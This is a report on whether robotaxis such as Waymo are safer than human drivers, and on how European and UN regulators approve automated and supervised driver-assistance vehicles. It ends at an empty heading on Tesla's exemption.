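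In 2016 the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, calculated how far an automated fleet would have to drive without a death to show that it is at least as safe as human drivers. If deaths occur at a rate r per mile, the chance of driving n miles without one is e^(−rn). Setting this chance to 5%, for 95% confidence, gives rn = 3.0, so n is about 3/r. At the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the fleet would have to drive 275 million miles (442 million km).

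EU statistics usually give deaths per inhabitant, so deaths per kilometre have to be estimated. Just under 20,000 people a year die on EU roads. About 250 million cars at 12,000 km each cover 3 trillion km a year, and vans, lorries, buses and motorcycles bring the total to perhaps 3.5 trillion. At the resulting rate of 5.7 deaths per billion km, an automated fleet would need to drive about 525 million km without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate is no higher. That distance would be 450 million km if the true total is 3 trillion km, and 600 million km if it is 4 trillion. In a country with half the EU's death rate per kilometre, the required distance doubles.

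That is the easy case, because it only rules out a rate worse than the human one. Estimating a death rate to within 20% with 95% confidence takes about 96 deaths, because the relative error is 1.96 divided by the square root of the number of deaths. At the European rate, a fleet as safe as human drivers would cover about 17 billion km before it recorded that many deaths.

*We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) reports two fatal crashes involving Waymo vehicles in about 127 million miles, neither of them directly Waymo's responsibility. Matthew Raifman, a researcher at Berkeley, told Zipper that this was a worse rate than that of American drivers, who cover about 80 million miles per death. The arithmetic is correct, but the evidence is very weak. Human drivers would have had 1.6 deaths over the same distance, and two crashes are consistent with a true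 rate anywhere from 85% below the human rate to about four and a half times that rate. Waymo also says that it has too few miles to judge deaths alone. Phil Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon, estimates that a clear comparison would require about 2 billion miles.

A fair count of deaths involving automated vehicles includes those the vehicles did not cause, because police data on human drivers also include vehicles caught up in crashes that others caused. *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)* (Alvarez, 2026) describes one such death in August 2026, when another vehicle struck a pedestrian and threw the person into the path of an empty Waymo.

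### What the other studies add

An average can hide a type of crash in which the automated car does worse. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type* (2025), by Kusano and colleagues at Waymo, therefore splits the data from 56.7 million driverless miles into eleven crash types, using the police data and the weighting by place described above. Collisions between vehicles at junctions fell the most, by 96% for those with injuries (interval 87% to 99%). Waymo did not do significantly worse in any group, although the study could have missed a moderate disadvantage in the small groups.

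The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared insurance claims instead of police reports. This partly avoids the reporting problem, since people who want compensation have a reason to come forward, and liability claims also give some indication of fault. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). Against human drivers in the newest cars, which have more safety equipment, the reductions were 86% and 90%. This comparison is especially useful because part of any robotaxi's advantage could come from being a new car.

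| Study | Waymo's driverless distance | Human comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kusano and colleagues | 56.7 million miles | Police data, adjusted for place and, for injuries, under-reporting | 96% fewer injury crashes at junctions |
| Swiss Re with Waymo | 25.3 million miles | Insurance claims | 88% fewer property claims, 92% fewer injury claims |
| Teoh and colleagues | About 50 million miles | Police data, with minor Waymo crashes removed | 68% fewer crashes, 81% fewer with injuries |
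| Waymo, to June 2026 | 271.3 million miles | Same method as Kusano and colleagues | 82% fewer injury crashes, 95% fewer serious ones |

Jang included operators that publish no mileage by comparing the mix of crash types instead of the crash rate. He used a language model to sort written accounts of 828 incidents from 2021 to 2024 into the federal crash types. Crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path made up less than half as large a share of driverless-car crashes as of human-driver crashes, and the share of single-vehicle crashes was at most 56% of the human share. In rear-end crashes of some severity, automated cars hit another vehicle about an eighth as often as they were hit, whereas for human drivers the two are equal. The mix of crashes cannot show whether a fleet crashes more or less overall, but it is consistent with the crash rates, which fall more for junction and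 single-vehicle crashes than for all crashes combined.

### Objections and how far they go

Most of the data come from Waymo. Henry Liu, who runs the University of Michigan's vehicle research centre, told Zipper in January 2026 that he had seen no unbiased, transparent analysis. Waymo pointed to its public files, which list the federal report number of each crash, and the IIHS study has since supplied much of what Liu asked for. The study still relies on Waymo's mileage, but the company would need to have overstated its distance threefold to erase the difference. The operators' written accounts of crashes are a bigger weakness. In 26 of Jang's crashes, the damage showed that the automated car was the striking vehicle, but his language model identified only seven of these from the operators' accounts alone. The finding by Teoh and colleagues that a Waymo was clearly or possibly the main cause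 of only 10 of its 64 crashes is therefore less reliable than the crash count itself.

A company can also choose flattering benchmarks. In June 2025, Waymo changed its public safety page to focus on the most severe outcomes, and it counts deaths together with serious injuries (Waymo, 2025). Both choices are reasonable because severe crashes rarely go unreported and deaths are too few to analyse separately. The figures for minor crashes can still be downloaded. The IIHS result is a useful check because Waymo did not choose the benchmark and the reduction is smaller.

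Empty cars are a more serious complication, because a robotaxi on its way to a customer has nobody inside to hurt. In the IIHS study, 31 of the 64 Waymo crashes involved empty cars. Jang found that 66% of human drivers' crashes above his severity threshold involved an injury, compared with 28% of driverless cars' crashes. The driverless figure rose to 44% when he counted only cars with someone on board, so empty cars explain about 42% of the gap. Waymo answers that its injury count includes people outside the car and that airbags deploy whether or not the seats are occupied. Crashes in which any vehicle's airbag deployed fell by 82%, the same as injury crashes, so the cars clearly avoid crashes as well as carrying fewer people.

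Frequent software updates also make crash statistics harder to interpret. Koopman argues that companies should "reset the odometer" after a major update, because miles driven by the old version are weak evidence of the new one's safety. Waymo replies that it tests every update and that splitting the data by version would leave too little to analyse. Both are right, so crash statistics always describe slightly out-of-date software, and regulators also need test results to assess an upcoming version.

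Zipper also reports doubts about the role of remote staff. Nobody outside the companies knows how much they contribute to the safety results, and Missy Cummings of George Mason University thinks a safety claim is incomplete without that information. This matters little to a passenger, because the crash rate covers the cars and their remote support together. It matters more to a city where an operator plans to run many more cars per remote worker, because the existing rate comes from a service with more remote staff per car.

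Crash rates leave out some failures of automated vehicles. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, many Waymos stopped where they were and blocked major junctions. A school district in Austin listed 19 cases of Waymos illegally passing its school buses, according to The Robot Report. California barred the company's driverless cars from freeways in November 2026 over incidents that involved no collision, according to *Waymo suspends driverless freeway rides nationwide after California ban* (Sataua, 2026). To match police practice, Waymo's comparison excludes crashes in which nothing touched its car, so if a driver swerves around a stalled robotaxi and hits a lorry, the crash is not counted. Crash statistics also don't include ambulance delays caused by blocked junctions. Waymo's low crash rate does not reflect such events, so a city has to count them separately.

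### Why driver-assistance miles mislead

Carmakers often claim that their Level 2 driver-assistance systems, which a human must supervise, are safer than human drivers because they cover more distance between crashes. This comparison is usually misleading because assisted and unassisted driving happen on different mixes of roads. Suppose that human drivers have one crash per million km on motorways and four on other roads, and do a quarter of their driving on motorways. Their average is 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 4 = 3.25 crashes per million km. If 90% of assisted driving is on motorways and the system has no effect on safety, the assisted average is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.3, which is 60% lower solely because of the difference in roads.

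Tesla now gives separate figures for motorways and other roads for its supervised system, which removes that error but leaves others. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) notes that the industry mostly compares its systems with average driving, which includes drunk drivers, when it should compare them with similar cars and drivers. People also tend to switch the assistant off when conditions get difficult.

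Even a perfectly matched comparison between supervised automated driving and human driving would not measure how safe the system is without a driver. If the system misses a red light and the driver brakes, the record shows a safe kilometre, so the result describes the human and the system together. Their combined performance can also get worse while the software improves, because supervising a machine that rarely fails is monotonous and people start to trust it too much. Waymo's figures leave out supervised miles for this reason.

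### What carries over to European streets

Botsch and Huber support their expectation of safer European roads with the study by Kusano and colleagues and the 90% claim about human error. The study shows that the technology can work on city streets, and it is much better evidence than the 90% claim. But its percentages do not transfer directly to Europe, because the reduction depends on how often local human drivers crash. If drivers in a European city have half as many crashes per kilometre as those in Phoenix, a robotaxi that performs exactly as it did in Phoenix has 0.64 times the crash rate of local drivers, instead of 0.32 times.

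Waymo's performance would probably be different in Europe. Its figures come from cities without appreciable snow, and few American streets have as many trams or cyclists as central Amsterdam. The evidence on cyclists has improved. The IIHS study included only three reportable crashes with cyclists, and its confidence interval ran from 62% fewer than human drivers to more than three times as many. By June 2026 Waymo had nine injury crashes with cyclists, compared with the 65 its benchmark predicts, and an exact confidence interval puts the reduction between 74% and 94%. But these results are for American cyclists on American streets, and they are not evidence about other companies' systems, such as the Pony.ai software used by the cars in Zagreb.

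When a fleet moves somewhere new, insurers use credibility weighting, in which its record from elsewhere sets the starting estimate and local experience gradually replaces it. A European authority can do something similar for robotaxis, and it would not need to wait long for enough data on injury crashes. At the rate in the IIHS data, 1.49 injury crashes per million miles, human drivers would have about ten in 11 million km. If the robotaxis had three, the 95% interval for their rate would just exclude the human rate. A hundred cars each driving 60,000 km a year would cover that distance in less than two years. The authority would need the operator's mileage and police data for the same streets, which are much easier to arrange before the service starts.

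### How safe is safe enough

The average human driver is the easiest standard to measure, and Waymo passes it on the present evidence. Supporters of this standard argue that more people will die if we wait for something better. Waymo cites a RAND modelling study which found that releasing cars only marginally safer than humans prevents more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. In GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, Jonathan Adkins, the head of that association of American state safety officials, complains that people expect automated cars to be flawless while accepting the deaths that human drivers cause. The argument for early release is strong if early cars keep improving and the public tolerates their mistakes. The second condition is doubtful, since a single crash in 2023, in which a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian, was enough to end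 that company's driverless service.

Critics answer that the average driver is a poor model, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) argues that the bar is too low. Bryan Reimer of MIT told Sataua that expanding robotaxi services would have to be "magnitudes safer". The obvious alternative is a competent and careful driver, which British law uses, but nobody records how many kilometres careful people drive. If, for example, 10% of driving is impaired or distracted and causes 40% of crashes, the other 90% has a crash rate of 0.6 ÷ 0.9, or two thirds of the average. Measured against that rate, Waymo's ratio in the IIHS study rises from 0.32 to 0.47, which is still less than half the careful driver's rate. The impaired or distracted 10% would have to cause about 71% of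 all crashes for careful drivers to do as well as Waymo.

The careful driver standard can also be used to judge single events. Waymo reconstructed fatal human crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its own system in place of the drivers involved. The system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the driver who had to react. Waymo fails the same test in the school bus cases, because a careful driver stops for school buses, and safe miles elsewhere don't offset that failure.

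A third standard is whether total harm falls. Zipper points out that it may not, because robotaxis add traffic. Waymo replies that traffic would have to grow by more than 80% to cancel its benefit. This understates its case, because at an 82% lower injury rate, each kilometre that humans no longer drive would have to be replaced by more than five robotaxi kilometres. But about half of Waymo's mileage in California is empty, so per kilometre with a passenger, its crash ratio in the IIHS study doubles to 0.63. Where passengers would otherwise have taken a tram, which is far safer than a car, the service could easily add harm even though its cars crash less often than the average human driver.

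This standard also means comparing automated vehicles with other safety measures. Zipper lists speed limiters in cars, protected cycle lanes and automatic traffic cameras, all of which have a proven effect and cost far less. Helsinki and Oslo have each gone a full year without a pedestrian or cyclist dying in traffic, and local leaders credit lower speed limits, wider pavements, higher charges for cars and stricter enforcement.

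## Getting an automated vehicle type-approved

A type-approval authority has to decide before the first car goes on sale, so it can't rely on crash records like Waymo's, which come from cars that have already driven millions of kilometres. Instead, it judges the design, the maker's working methods and a limited number of tests. The European Commission's 2022 regulation sets the procedure for Level 4 vehicles in the EU. It covers vehicles that drive themselves within a predefined area, such as a robotaxi district, vehicles that run on a fixed route between two hubs, and automated valet parking.

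Under the regulation, a risk is unreasonable if it is higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in a comparable service. A footnote gives an indicative limit of one death per ten million hours of operation. At an average speed of 30 km/h, that equals 3.3 deaths per billion km, compared with a rough estimate of 5.7 for EU roads. No manufacturer can prove by test driving that its vehicle meets this limit, because showing it with 95% confidence would require 30 million hours without a death, which would take 50 test cars running ten hours a day about 164 years. The manufacturer therefore has to persuade the authority by other means.

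### Defining the vehicle and its limits

The manufacturer applies, even if another company will run the taxis. It picks one national authority, which usually leaves much of the testing to a technical service (a testing organisation the authority has designated). The application starts with a description of the system, its sensors and its ODD.

Two vehicles belong to the same type if they have the same automated driving system design and the same features that significantly influence how the system performs. The manufacturer must tell the authority if it changes a sensor or how the sensor is mounted, and the authority then assesses the change. An inspector can later use the approved software's identification number to check which version a car is running. Cybersecurity and software updates need separate approvals under UN Regulations 155 and 156.

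At this stage, the authority mainly checks whether the car can recognise the limits of its ODD. The car must detect rain, snow, fog, poor light and missing lane markings where these matter, and it must anticipate leaving the ODD. An application is weak if it describes limits that the car cannot measure. "No heavy rain" is too vague unless the maker also gives the rainfall, or the loss of sensor range, at which the car makes its minimal-risk manoeuvre. Limits that differ between documents also weaken an application, for example a top speed of 50 km/h in the description and 40 km/h in the test reports.

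The system must also obey the traffic rules of the country where it drives. An annex to the certificate lists the member states and areas for which the manufacturer has declared that compliance with these rules was assessed. A robotaxi can therefore hold an approval that is valid across the EU even if its file contains nothing about whether it follows, for example, Dutch rules on giving way to cyclists.

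### The safety management system

A safety management system is the set of processes a manufacturer uses to find and control risks, from the first design to the scrapping of the last car. The authority audits it separately and issues a certificate that lasts at most three years. Auditors look at how the company tracks requirements, failures and software releases, whether its safety and cybersecurity departments talk to each other, and how it collects data on incidents. The company must also arrange independent internal audits, for example every two years.

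Many robotaxi companies buy their driving software. Since March 2026, European Commission rules have required the manufacturer to extend its safety management from its suppliers to every organisation that helps develop, build or deploy the system. If the safety management certificate expires or the authority withdraws it, the vehicle may also lose its approval.

A company can easily write a procedure without following it, so a good auditor asks for records. For example, the auditor can pick a real software error and trace it from the first report through the repair and the new tests to the release. A company that can produce the procedure but not these records is not using its safety management system in practice.

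### Faults and misjudgements

The hazard analysis has to cover two kinds of danger, and an assessor must be competent in the standard for each.

Under ISO 26262, the standard for electronic faults, engineers rate each hazard by how badly it could hurt people, how often the situation arises and how easily someone could keep control. The combined rating runs from A to D, and D requires the strictest development methods. For example, a fault that makes a car pull slowly to one side at speed could kill, and driving at speed is common. The hazard gets a B if nearly every driver could correct the steering, but a D if nobody is at the wheel. Makers often build automated cars from existing models, and an application that copies the old ratings understates the danger. An assessor can spot this quickly by checking which ratings still depend on a driver keeping control.

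ISO 21448 covers systems that work as designed but still make dangerous errors. For example, a cyclist approaches with a low sun behind them, and the software mistakes the cyclist for a shadow even though the camera performs to specification. A search for faults will not find this problem because nothing has broken. Engineers following the standard therefore look for dangerous situations they do not yet know about, then improve the system or exclude those situations from the ODD.

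The Commission's regulation requires the analysis to trace possible accidents back to their causes in the design, and the failure of each part forward to its effects. The analysis must also cover lost connections, absent remote staff, poor maintenance and passengers who misuse the car. The authority should worry if the list of misjudgements did not grow during a year of road testing, because either the roads were too easy or nobody recorded what went wrong.

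### Scenarios and tests

The maker then turns the ODD and the hazards into scenarios. Nominal scenarios are everyday situations, such as a car ahead slowing down. Critical scenarios combine rare or difficult conditions, such as a pedestrian crossing in heavy rain. Failure scenarios involve a defect in the system or the vehicle.

The regulation sets numerical requirements for some situations. At up to 60 km/h, the car must avoid hitting a pedestrian who crosses in plain view at 5 km/h or less, or a cyclist who crosses at 15 km/h or less. If something hides the person until the last moment, the car must reduce its impact speed by at least 20 km/h. The manufacturer must derive the remaining scenarios itself, and the authority can check them against the ODD line by line. The scenarios are incomplete if the ODD has tram tracks but no scenario includes a tram, or if every pedestrian walks at 5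 km/h and none runs, as children do.

Simulation lets engineers vary each scenario thousands of times, but the maker has to show that the simulator is accurate enough for the purpose. If the car stops in 18 m on the track but in 17 m in the simulator, a simulated stop half a metre short of a pedestrian would probably be a collision on the road. The authority should look for such a comparison and a safety margin based on it.

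The regulation is unclear about who judges the expertise of the people who run the simulations. It bars the authority from substituting "its judgment" of their expertise "with that of the manufacturer". This could mean that the authority must form its own view, or that it must accept the manufacturer's. The guidance for assessors should clarify which is meant.

Simulation alone is never enough for approval. The authority must carry out or witness a minimum set of physical tests, as far as they fit the ODD. In one, the car turns right across the path of a cyclist who is going straight on. In another, the vehicle ahead swerves and reveals a stationary obstacle. Another checks that the car does not brake harder than 5 m/s² for a harmless object such as a manhole lid. Testers also feed in false signals to imitate a failed part and watch how the car responds.

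The authority chooses the combinations of speed, distance, target and road curvature to test, and can add scenarios. This makes it harder for a maker to tune the system to the exact test values. The maker must also show that the car remains under control in conditions that nobody tested. Applications tend to include little evidence of this, and some use results from an older software version without explaining why they still apply.

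### The safety case

A safety case connects all this material in one argument, made up of claims, the reasoning behind them and the evidence. The 2022 regulation requires the same thing under the name "safety concept".

A maker might claim that its robotaxi is no more dangerous to pedestrians at night than a careful driver, arguing that the car detects people in the dark from 45 m away, stops from 40 km/h in well under that distance and slows down beside parked cars. It would support this with measured detection distances, braking tests and speed records. The assessor then looks for weaknesses in the argument, checking, for example, whether the test pedestrians wore dark clothes and whether it rained during the tests. If most of the missed detections happened in rain, the maker has to exclude rain at night from the operational design domain (ODD) or give up the claim.

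Weak safety cases often support one claim with another claim, or contain only favourable evidence. It is worse still if the maker set its targets after seeing the results, and the dates on the documents will usually show this.

The manufacturer must show that the system does not raise the risk overall or in any safety-relevant scenario. This is a stricter test than comparing average crash rates.

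The assessment consists largely of spot checks. Confidential analyses stay with the manufacturer, which lets inspectors see them on site and keeps them for ten years after production ends. If the approval authority is satisfied, it issues the certificate, but the manufacturer remains responsible for safety throughout the system's life. The quality of the decision depends heavily on the inspectors' skill, and a manufacturer that can choose its authority has some incentive to avoid the most demanding one.

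### A careful driver on the motorway

Level 3 motorway systems fall under a different rule, UN Regulation 157. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), from the law firm Covington, wrongly classes it as a driver-assistance rule. The regulation dates from 2020 and at first allowed speeds of up to 60 km/h on roads where pedestrians and cyclists are prohibited and opposing traffic is physically separated. A 2022 amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h and permitted automatic lane changes.

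The regulation includes a model of a competent and careful driver, which gives makers and authorities a benchmark for judging which crashes are unavoidable. This driver notices a car cutting in once it has moved 37.5 cm from the centre of its lane. The driver then takes 0.4 seconds to judge the risk, 0.75 seconds to start braking and 0.6 seconds to reach full braking of 0.774 g, or 7.6 m/s².

Suppose a car is travelling at 60 km/h in dense traffic when another car moves in front of it at 30 km/h. The gap initially closes at 8.33 m/s. It shrinks by 9.6 m in the 1.15 seconds before the driver brakes, by 4.5 m while the braking builds up and by another 2.4 m before the speeds match. The driver therefore needs a gap of 16.5 m when they notice the other car.

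The regulation measures the gap when the other car is 30 cm over the lane marking. In a lane of normal width, a car moving sideways at 1 m/s reaches that point about 0.7 seconds after the careful driver notices it. The gap shrinks by 6 m in that time, so the driver must still have 10.5 m left at that point.

The automated system has to do better, avoiding the crash whenever the time to collision is more than v/(2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds, where v is the closing speed in m/s. At a closing speed of 30 km/h, that is 1.04 seconds, or 8.7 m. The 2022 regulation for fully automated vehicles uses a similar formula with 0.25 seconds instead of 0.35, and a version with gentler braking for vehicles that carry standing passengers.

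| Who or what has to avoid the crash | Gap needed when the other car is 30 cm over the line |
|---|---|
| Careful driver in the model | 10.5 m |
| Level 3 system, UN Regulation 157 | 8.7 m |
| Fully automated vehicle, passengers belted | 7.9 m |
| Fully automated vehicle, passengers standing or unbelted | 15.8 m |

If the gap is 9.5 m, the careful driver hits the other car at a relative speed of about 14 km/h, while a Level 3 system must not hit it. A shuttle bus with standing passengers gets more leeway because the formula assumes it brakes at only 2.4 m/s² so that they don't fall.

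The model driver is less careful than its name suggests, because it reacts only once another vehicle starts to move sideways. A good driver sees that the next lane is slowing, expects someone to pull out and eases off early. The formula for fully automated vehicles assumes braking at 6 m/s² in all weather, which no car can achieve on snow. The manufacturer therefore has to make the car drive more slowly in snow, so that gaps close more slowly, or exclude snow from the ODD.

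### UN Regulation 185 and Global Technical Regulation 26

In June 2026, WP.29 voted on two instruments, UN Regulation 185 and Global Technical Regulation 26. Both cover all systems from Level 3 upwards, and their technical content is almost the same. Countries that apply the UN regulation will recognise each other's approvals, but the global technical regulation does not provide for mutual recognition.

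Their legal status differs too. Twelve parties voted to establish the global technical regulation on 24 June 2026, while Albania, Azerbaijan and Tunisia abstained, according to the voting record reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). Countries that voted in favour must begin a national process to adopt it but can decide against adoption. They then explain why in writing, according to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

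UN Regulation 185 is still a draft. In its notice of 30 July 2026, the United Nations (2026) gave the countries in the underlying 1958 agreement six months to object. The regulation will enter into force when that period ends, around 30 January 2027, unless more than a fifth of them object. The one-month estimate from UN News was therefore wrong for both instruments. Rejection is unlikely because the 27 EU countries, which could block the regulation on their own in an agreement of about 60 parties, backed it through the EU.

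Both instruments require an audited safety management system, a safety case, credible testing, monitoring after the sale and a data recorder. The standard is again a competent and careful human driver. Most requirements state results in general terms, such as "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision". Sidley points out that the global technical regulation sets no objective, quantitative performance requirements.

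The drafts deliberately rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods, as Japan's representative explained to WP.29 (GlobalAutoRegs, *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*, 2026). This is sensible because the same rule has to fit both a parking system and a motorway lorry, and a maker could train a neural network to pass any test it knew in advance.

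Single measurements also identify danger poorly. The European Commission tested several on American driving data with 1,402 crashes, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026). On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, time to collision scored 0.83 at distinguishing crashes from normal driving, and distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.88. Any fixed limit on such a measure would fail some safe driving and pass some dangerous driving.

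The drawback is that two authorities can read the same safety case and disagree, and under mutual recognition the more lenient decision then applies in other countries too. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) records that when Switzerland asked which authorities must meet the draft's rules on competence, Britain replied that only those granting approvals must. A country that accepts an approval from abroad therefore depends on the inspectors there. A draft guidance document with explanations and examples should narrow the differences. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) notes that China is going further by writing a national rule based on the global one, with more detailed requirements. The EU's 2022 regulation already contains figures for pedestrians and cut-ins, and the EU would be wise to keep them when it adopts Regulation 185.

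Some of the strongest criticism of the rules comes from the governments that wrote them. In papers for an expert meeting in October 2026, Britain listed requirements that the assessment does not check and assessments that match no requirement. It asked whether to rewrite the assessment chapter or remove it.

Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway, together with the European Transport Safety Council, a campaign group, objected to the rules on handing control back to a human. One passage could be read as requiring the system to switch off whenever the user asks. They want the system to hand over only to someone in a position to drive, to reduce its own control gradually and to bring the car to a safe stop if the person does not engage in time. The objections are serious for Level 3 cars, because the user may have been watching a film a few seconds earlier.

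Japan proposed examining whether end-to-end systems need their own rules. A safety case normally traces a claim to the part of the system that fulfils it. With an end-to-end network, the manufacturer has to rely much more on test results, and the current text does not specify how much more test evidence is enough.

Stefano Ammirati of the FIA, the international motoring federation, says in the federation's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) that the rules are the beginning of a framework and not a "definitive validation of this technology". He also warns against shifting responsibility to the user while the system drives.

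The global rule will probably have little direct effect in the United States. Federal law requires safety standards to be specific and objective, which a safety case is not, and Sidley thinks the country will almost certainly not adopt the rule. NHTSA is instead updating its voluntary guidance and taking comments until July 2027.

### What the AI Act adds

Botsch and Huber's study for STOA correctly states that the EU's AI Act treats automated driving systems as high-risk, but this classification affects carmakers far less than the term suggests.

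Under Article 6(1) of the AI Act, an AI system is high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that is covered by any of the EU laws listed in Annex I and must be assessed by an outside body. Section B of that annex includes the general vehicle approval regulation and the General Safety Regulation, so an automated driving system is high-risk. But under Article 2(2), only Articles 6(1), 102 to 109 and 112 apply to products covered by Section B. The Act's own duties for high-risk systems, such as its conformity assessment, therefore do not apply.

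Articles 102 to 109 of the AI Act amend the vehicle laws. When the Commission writes new rules under those laws for AI safety components, it must take into account the Act's requirements on matters such as risk management, training data, record-keeping and human oversight. Carmakers will have to comply with these requirements only if a later version of the type-approval rules includes them.

Carmakers do not have to submit a separate AI Act file for their driving systems, even after the Act's high-risk rules for products take effect. Article 6(1) was originally due to apply from 2 August 2027, but EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone the high-risk rules for products to 2 August 2028. The Act's full set of duties does apply to AI that a city buys to control its traffic, because Annex III covers safety components for managing road traffic.

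### An order for 4,000 robotaxis a year

An operator that wants 4,000 robotaxis a year will first be limited by the small-series cap of 1,500 registrations per type, which leaves it 2,500 cars short if it uses only one type. The cap applies to the Union as a whole, so spreading the cars over several countries does not help.

Three types would allow 4,500 registrations, but a new colour or seat is not enough to make a new type. The same software could drive all three vehicles, but each would need its own approval because its brakes and sensor positions are different. Britain has suggested approving a driving system separately from the vehicle, which could avoid some of the repetition. Its paper also lists difficulties with this, including unclear legal responsibility when the supplier and the carmaker each hold part of the evidence.

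Article 39 of the general vehicle approval regulation also allows exemptions for new technology that does not fit the existing rules, if the vehicle is at least as safe as one that meets them. A national authority can grant a provisional approval at once, but until the Commission decides, it is valid only in that country and any others that choose to accept it. The Commission can also limit the number of vehicles. This route might suit an operator that wants all its cars in one country.

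The operator could also wait for the Commission to lift the cap. In 2022 the Commission planned to adopt rules for unlimited series by July 2024, but so far it has done so only for valet parking. That case shows that the Commission must first be sure the vehicles can comply with the ordinary steering and braking rules, and then add technical requirements for the specific use. UN amendments had made compliance possible for valet parking, and Regulation 2026/481 added the parking requirements.

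Those requirements are stricter than the ones for robotaxis in that the car must avoid every collision with people or obstacles in its path. The maker names the smallest person the system can detect, and testers place an object of that size behind bends and just beyond the ends of ramps. An authority should ask whether the smallest person is a standing adult or a crawling toddler.

As the last step, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/1188* (2026) added valet parking to the list of requirements for unlimited series, along with supervised driver assistance under UN Regulation 171. The Commission adopted it on 23 March 2026, but it took effect on 22 June, more than three months after the technical rules appeared.

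Robotaxis need the same sequence. In June 2026 WP.29 also removed one obstacle by amending about 90 older regulations to fit vehicles without a steering wheel or pedals. UN Regulation 185 could supply the technical requirements from the end of January 2027, and Inside Global Tech expects the EU to incorporate it soon after its adoption. If the EU moves as fast as it did on the valet parking rules, unlimited approval would be possible in the second half of 2027 at the earliest, though the Commission's record suggests it will take much longer.

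The operator can reasonably order 1,500 cars of one type for the first year and make the remaining 2,500 conditional on a change in the rules. Even if the cap stays, the operator would reach 4,000 cars in the third year, because the cap limits new registrations rather than fleet size. The manufacturer should start the safety management audit now, since every route requires it, and structure its safety case to fit Regulation 185 as well. The contract needs a clause on who bears the cost if the cap is still in place when the second order is due.

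## Approving driver assistance that still needs a supervising driver

Carmakers can already sell any number of cars with supervised driver assistance that meets UN Regulation 171, while robotaxis still have to wait for approval without a limit on numbers. Authorities have to judge these Level 2 systems together with the driver who supervises them. Tesla wants to go further than the regulation allows, and EU countries may vote on its request on 15 December 2026.

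### What UN Regulation 171 requires

UN Regulation No 171 took effect in September 2024 and covers systems that help with steering and speed for long stretches. Its original text (*Official Journal of the European Union*, 2024) requires the car to monitor the driver's hands and eyes. If the driver lets go of the wheel above 10 km/h, a request to hold it must follow within five seconds, or within ten if the system can confirm that the driver is watching the road. Looking at the dashboard does not count as watching the road.

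A driver who looks away gets a series of warnings. The table shows the latest time each warning can come after the driver's eyes leave the road, and how far the car travels by then. The last column applies to hands-off driving, which a 2025 amendment allows on motorways.

| Latest moment for each step | At 50 km/h | Hands-off at 130 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Request to look at the road | 5 s, 69 m | 3.5 s, 126 m |
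| Stronger request with sound or vibration | 8 s, 111 m | 6.5 s, 235 m |
| Order to take control | 13 s, 181 m | 11.5 s, 415 m |
| Car begins to stop itself | 18 s, 250 m | 16.5 s, 596 m |

After more than one forced stop, the system must stay off until the driver next starts the car.

Under these limits, a look back at the road can count as renewed attention after as little as 0.2 seconds. A driver could therefore read a phone for 4.9 seconds, look up for 0.2 and repeat this without ever reaching the first limit. Makers must deal with repeated short glances, but the regulation leaves the method largely to them. The 2025 text (Official Journal of the European Union, 2025) requires an immediate new request if the driver responds to one and soon looks away again, but this helps only after a first request. An authority should test the phone-reading pattern directly.

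The 2025 text lets makers drop the hands-on requests on motorways at up to 130 km/h. The system must still ask the driver to hold the wheel at least five seconds before it reaches a foreseeable limit. It may also start manoeuvres itself, such as a lane change the driver has neither ordered nor confirmed, but only on motorways and their slip roads, and only while the hands-on requests are active, so not during hands-free driving. The driver must have time to refuse the manoeuvre, and the system may not start one within seven seconds of asking the driver to look at the road.

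Drivers may choose a speed above the limit, but the system may not offer a preset margin, such as "always 10% over". When the limit drops, the car must slow down to match it unless the driver has already set a lower speed.

### How a driver who trusts the system fails

The regulation's introduction warns that drivers trust a better system more and supervise it less. It also says that driver monitoring cannot directly detect "cognitive disengagement", in which a driver looks at the road without thinking about it.

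Experiments support both points. In a field trial that IIHS published in 2021, a small group of drivers used a Volvo system that steered and kept its distance from the car ahead. After a month they were more than twice as likely to show signs of inattention as at the start. In a 2018 test-track study, Trent Victor and colleagues at Volvo had 76 people supervise a very reliable system for half an hour, until it failed to react to an obstacle in its path. Reminders had kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, so they would have passed every check in the table above, but 21 of the 76 (28%) hit the obstacle while looking at it. They had expected the car to deal with it. Some may not have minded hitting the obstacle, which for part of the group was only a rubbish bag. With 76 people, the true share could also be from about 19% to 39%.

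A 2019 review by Bo Zhang and colleagues, covering 129 studies, found that people took an average of about 2.7 seconds to take over from an automated system, with averages in individual experiments ranging from 0.7 to almost 20 seconds. Many of those experiments allowed people to look away, so an attentive Level 2 driver should be faster. For hands-off driving, Regulation 171 requires manufacturers to assume a reaction time of at least one second unless they can show that a shorter one is safe. At 130 km/h, a car travels 36 m in one second and 98 m in 2.7 seconds.

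American crash files show the same failure of supervision on the road. In April 2024 NHTSA closed its investigation of Autopilot, Tesla's older assistance system. In 211 of the 467 crashes it had enough information to classify, the Tesla hit something that an attentive driver would have had time to react to. These counts are not crash rates. In a 2019 crash in Florida, for which a jury later held Tesla partly liable, the driver had been reaching for his phone.

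### Tesla's exemption, step by step

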